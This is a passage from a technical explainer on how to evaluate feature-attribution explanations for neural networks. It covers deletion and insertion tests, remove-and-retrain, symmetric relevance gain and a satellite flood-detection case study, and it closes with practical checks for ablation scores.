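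The test is still commonly used, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises feature rankings directly for the area under such curves. A good result on the test is weaker evidence for a method designed to do well on it.

### The test needs a baseline too

The deletion test replaces features with a baseline, so its results depend on the baseline just as the scores do. This can make the test circular. In Picard and colleagues' linear models, for example, a test that replaces features with zeros favours ablation that also uses zeros. When they compared more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the ranking also changed with the test's baseline, so someone who wants a particular method to win can look for a baseline that favours it.

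The insertion test gave more stable rankings, but probably for a bad reason. It starts from the baseline, so it gives higher scores to methods that make the image recognisable to the network in fewer steps.

The deletion test also suits only some kinds of score. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the test rates the gradient barely better than random numbers on linear models, although the gradient describes the local behaviour of such models exactly. Suppose a feature has a slope of 2 and a baseline of 0. Replacing a value of 3 with the baseline lowers the output by 6, but replacing a value of −3 raises it by 6, and the test then counts the feature's high score as a mistake. The slope predicts both changes correctly, since the feature moves down from 3 and up from −3.

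Their directed test adjusts the sign of each change in output to account for the direction the feature moved and the sign of its score. They tried it on 4,744 versions of seven explanation methods, using credit records and photographs of skin. With this correction, the gradient did much better than the other methods on linear models. The correction helped less on images, perhaps because each step replaces many pixels that move in different directions. The test also ran eight to ten times faster than an existing test for local scores that averages over many random changes. The undirected test is the relevant one for ablation scores, which compare the input with a baseline.

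### Retraining after removal

The output can also fall because the altered input is unlike the training data. To measure how large this effect can be, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained the same kind of network from scratch on such images, it reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs.

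Their alternative to the deletion test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image using the original network.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scored pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat the training five times to check that the result is stable.

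A larger drop in accuracy indicates better scores. On three collections of photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, integrated gradients or the related method guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. Two methods that combine the squared gradients or the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image did much better than random. The experiments didn't include ablation scores.

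Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They deliberately ranked the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. In the earlier height example, the retrained model switches from centimetres to inches, so ROAR penalises an explanation that correctly ranks the centimetres first. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, rather than those of a particular model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that the accuracy a retrained model can reach depends on how much information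 about the class remains in the altered data.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR doesn't evaluate the original model, and that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed. But they argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original model too. ROAR is therefore more informative when accuracy falls than when it doesn't. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) suggests that in its tabular data, combinations of other columns may have replaced the removed ones and prevented a large loss of accuracy.

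The new network can also learn to recognise a dog in the altered images from the shape of the hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant by Rong and colleagues that fills the holes with noisy interpolated values to hide their outlines. Pixels with negative scores cause a similar problem, according to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), because they stay in the image and can reveal the object when they overlap it.

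### Why the order of removal changes the winner

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) keep the original model and measure how much each kind of replacement disrupts it. They replace random patches of an image and record the probability the network still assigns to the original class. They call this the R-OMS score, for "reference-out-of-model-scope". A high score means the network still recognises the altered image.

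The choice of replacement affected this score most, followed by the number of patches and the network, and the shape of the patches mattered least. Filling the gaps with a diffusion model gave the highest scores. Patches from other photographs gave low scores because, although real, they did not match the rest of the image. Two networks with the same architecture also reacted very differently to patches of the mean colour. The one trained with a more elaborate procedure confidently recognised even heavily covered images. How natural an altered image looks to a person therefore does not reliably predict how a given network will react.

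A high R-OMS score doesn't prove that a replacement is good, though. A replacement that changed nothing would get the highest score, and a diffusion model that redraws the missing ear comes close to changing nothing.

Blücher and colleagues then combined five replacements, four patch counts and two networks into 40 versions of the deletion test. They used each version to rank five explanation methods and a random control on 100 photographs. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when they removed the highest-scored patches first, and 23 when they removed the lowest-scored patches first.

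Part of the reason is that the area under the curve must lie between 0 and 1. Let R be the area when patches are removed in random order, which is also the average R-OMS score. Even a perfect ranking can lower the area by at most R when the highest-scored patches are removed first, and raise it by at most 1 − R when the lowest-scored are removed first. If the replacement is harsh and R is 0.1, removing the top patches first can hardly separate a good method from a random one, but the reverse order can raise the area by up to 0.9. If the replacement is mild and R is 0.8, removing the top patches first can lower the area by up to 0.8, while the reverse order can raise it by only 0.2.

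They therefore combine both orders into the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

SRG = area with the lowest scores removed first − area with the highest scores removed first.

A random ranking scores zero on average, whatever the replacement. In the dog example, the ablation ranking scores 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05 and the Shapley ranking scores 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. Across the 40 versions of the test, the SRG produced only seven different rankings, which differed mainly in how they ordered the weaker methods. But Picard and colleagues found disagreement when they tried the SRG with more methods and baselines, and a consistent ranking isn't necessarily correct.

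On photographs cut into 25 patches, removing one patch at a time achieved an SRG of 0.33. Integrated gradients achieved 0.23, and Shapley values achieved 0.40 to 0.47, depending on what replaced the removed patches. Plain ablation therefore did far better than random, but considering combinations of patches improved the score.

These experiments also show how much the circularity matters. Shapley values generally did best when they used the same replacement as the test, and in the exceptions they were within 0.002 of the best. Using a different replacement lowered the SRG by up to 0.07. Shapley values computed with a different replacement still beat every other method, so their advantage didn't come only from matching the test.

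### Random controls and the settings that matter

A steep curve can also mislead in tabular data. In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) tested replacing each ablated feature with the value farthest from its original one. On an artificial dataset, the model's performance collapsed within the first 15% of features ablated, and even fell below that of a model trained on shuffled labels, which have no real relationship to the features. They concluded that a steeper decline doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

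They proposed using the shuffled-label model's results as a warning threshold, since results below it probably reflect strange inputs. They also added four columns of random numbers to the data and advised against reading much into features that rank below them. As a further control, they removed the features in random order and measured the area between the resulting curve and the curve for the real ranking. The average area for explanations of single predictions was 0.229 when the baselines were rows from the opposite class, but 0.037 when they were the five most similar rows. Similar rows leave little difference to explain, which may be why those rankings were close to random.

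Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, used the SRG to test which settings matter most for images, comparing over 300 combinations on three networks and 1,000 photographs. The formula that turns the outputs into scores made little difference, although it is usually what distinguishes one named method from another. The choice of altered images mattered much more. Removing one patch at a time gave an average SRG of 0.133 with each of five formulas, while using several thousand random combinations of patches gave 0.24 to 0.26.

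They also replaced the square grid with superpixels, which are irregular patches that follow the image's edges and colours, and let the scores fade gradually across patch borders. Together, these changes raised LIME's average SRG from 0.149 to 0.182. This is compatible with the small effect of patch shape that Blücher and colleagues found, because they measured how much the shape disrupts the network and not how well the scores rank the patches.

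### Five replacements on flood images

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, shows how far these settings can change an explanation. It examines a network that finds floodwater in satellite radar images. Water usually looks dark in these images because its smooth surface reflects little of the signal back to the satellite.

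The dataset contains about 450 hand-labelled images, each 512 by 512 pixels, of eleven floods. The network is a U-Net, a common design that here labels each pixel as water or background. To score a patch, Schlegel and Hänsch replaced it and measured the average fall in the probability of water across the area where the network had predicted water. They left the patch itself out of the average, so the score measures its influence on the prediction elsewhere.

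They compared five replacements:

- the channel minimum;
- the mean of the background pixels;
- a single value drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the patch's surroundings;
- a random patch from another image;
- the patch's own pixels in shuffled order.

Replacing patches with the background mean, the surrounding values or patches from other images produced broadly similar maps. This agreement is limited evidence that the maps don't depend on the choice of replacement, because most of the dataset is background, so all three methods usually replace a patch with something like background.

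Replacing patches with the channel minimum gave positive scores almost everywhere, with higher scores for the background than for the water. The network tends to classify these dark patches as water, so they remove evidence for the background. Shuffling mainly highlighted shorelines, where it mixes water and land pixels.

Some maps contradicted each other. In images of wide rivers, the background mean gave water positive scores and the background negative ones, while shuffling reversed both signs. The signs also depended on the scene. With the background mean, water supported the prediction in images of wide rivers but counted against it in images that were mostly water.

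Schlegel and Hänsch checked the maps with a deletion test. They first tried removing patches by adding random noise, but the network classified the noisy patches as water regardless of their original content and no longer reliably detected real water. They therefore replaced water pixels with the image's background mean and background pixels with its water mean. They measured the result with the Dice score, which compares the predicted water with the labelled water and is 1 for a perfect match. They excluded very cloudy images, which left 44 test images.

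The table gives the approximate area under the Dice curve when the highest-scored patches are removed first. For two types of scene, it gives the early drop in the Dice score instead.

| Scene | Channel minimum | Three background-like replacements | Shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly water | Above 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wide rivers | Above 0.7 | Fell to 0.3 within the first 30% of patches | 0.7 |
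| Narrow rivers | Above 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Tiny, scattered branches | Above 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Isolated spots of water | Above 0.7 | Fell to 0.3 within the first 10% of patches | 0.3 |

When patches were replaced with the channel minimum, the Dice score stayed near 0.8 for much of the test. In images of narrow rivers and scattered branches, it dropped sharply only after 85% to 95% of the patches had been replaced, when the test reached the water. No replacement value was best in every case, but maps that ranked water above the background consistently did better.

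The design of the test may explain part of that result. Replacing water with background values is meant to make the network miss the water, and the Dice score measures how well the network finds it. A map that ranks water first therefore has an advantage, regardless of why it does so. Schlegel and Hänsch suspect that shuffling benefited from this. In images with small patches of water, shuffling breaks up the shorelines, which gives the water high scores even if the network is only reacting to the broken edges.

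### The effect of patch size

Schlegel and Hänsch also compared square patches of 8, 32 and 128 pixels per side with superpixels of similar sizes, with the background mean as the baseline throughout. Each of the largest squares covers 1/16 of the image, and each of the smallest covers about 1/4,000. Scores shrank along with the patches because replacing a small area changes the prediction less, so the size of a score means little unless the patch size is known.

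Large squares often covered both a narrow river and its banks, so their scores mixed the effects of water and land. Superpixels followed the river's outline more closely and reduced this mixing. Small squares also showed finer detail, but there are more of them to score. Without overlap, an image contains 4,096 squares of 8 pixels per side, 256 of 32 or 16 of 128. These conclusions about patch size come from looking at the maps, since the deletion test covered only 32-pixel patches.

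### Checks for a set of ablation scores

None of these studies identifies one best setting, so a single map is weak evidence. A more reliable approach is to compute the scores with at least two baselines and two ways of grouping the features, then check which features stay near the top. The baselines should differ in kind. On the flood images, the three background-like replacements gave similar results that contradicted those from shuffling, so testing only those three would have missed the contradiction.

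The ranking should also beat random rankings tested with the same replacement. Suppose that removing the ten highest-scored patches of a photograph lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.3. This drop is good evidence for the ranking if removing random sets of ten patches leaves the probability at 0.85, but not if it lowers the probability to 0.35. The random sets should have a similar shape to the highest-scored set, for instance the same block of patches moved elsewhere in the image, because scattered black squares can disrupt a network more than a solid block.

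Ablating the top features together also shows whether their separate scores can be added. Redundant features may not rank among the top, so this check should also ablate likely duplicates, such as the two ears, together.

Reporting the sum of the scores next to the total change also helps. In the dog example, the scores add up to 0.2 and the total change is 0.8, so the scores leave out most of the effect. A small gap is less informative, since interactions can cancel each other out. Most of these checks take few extra runs. For an image with 196 patches, the scores take 197 runs, while the fully ablated image, one joint ablation and 20 random controls add only 22.
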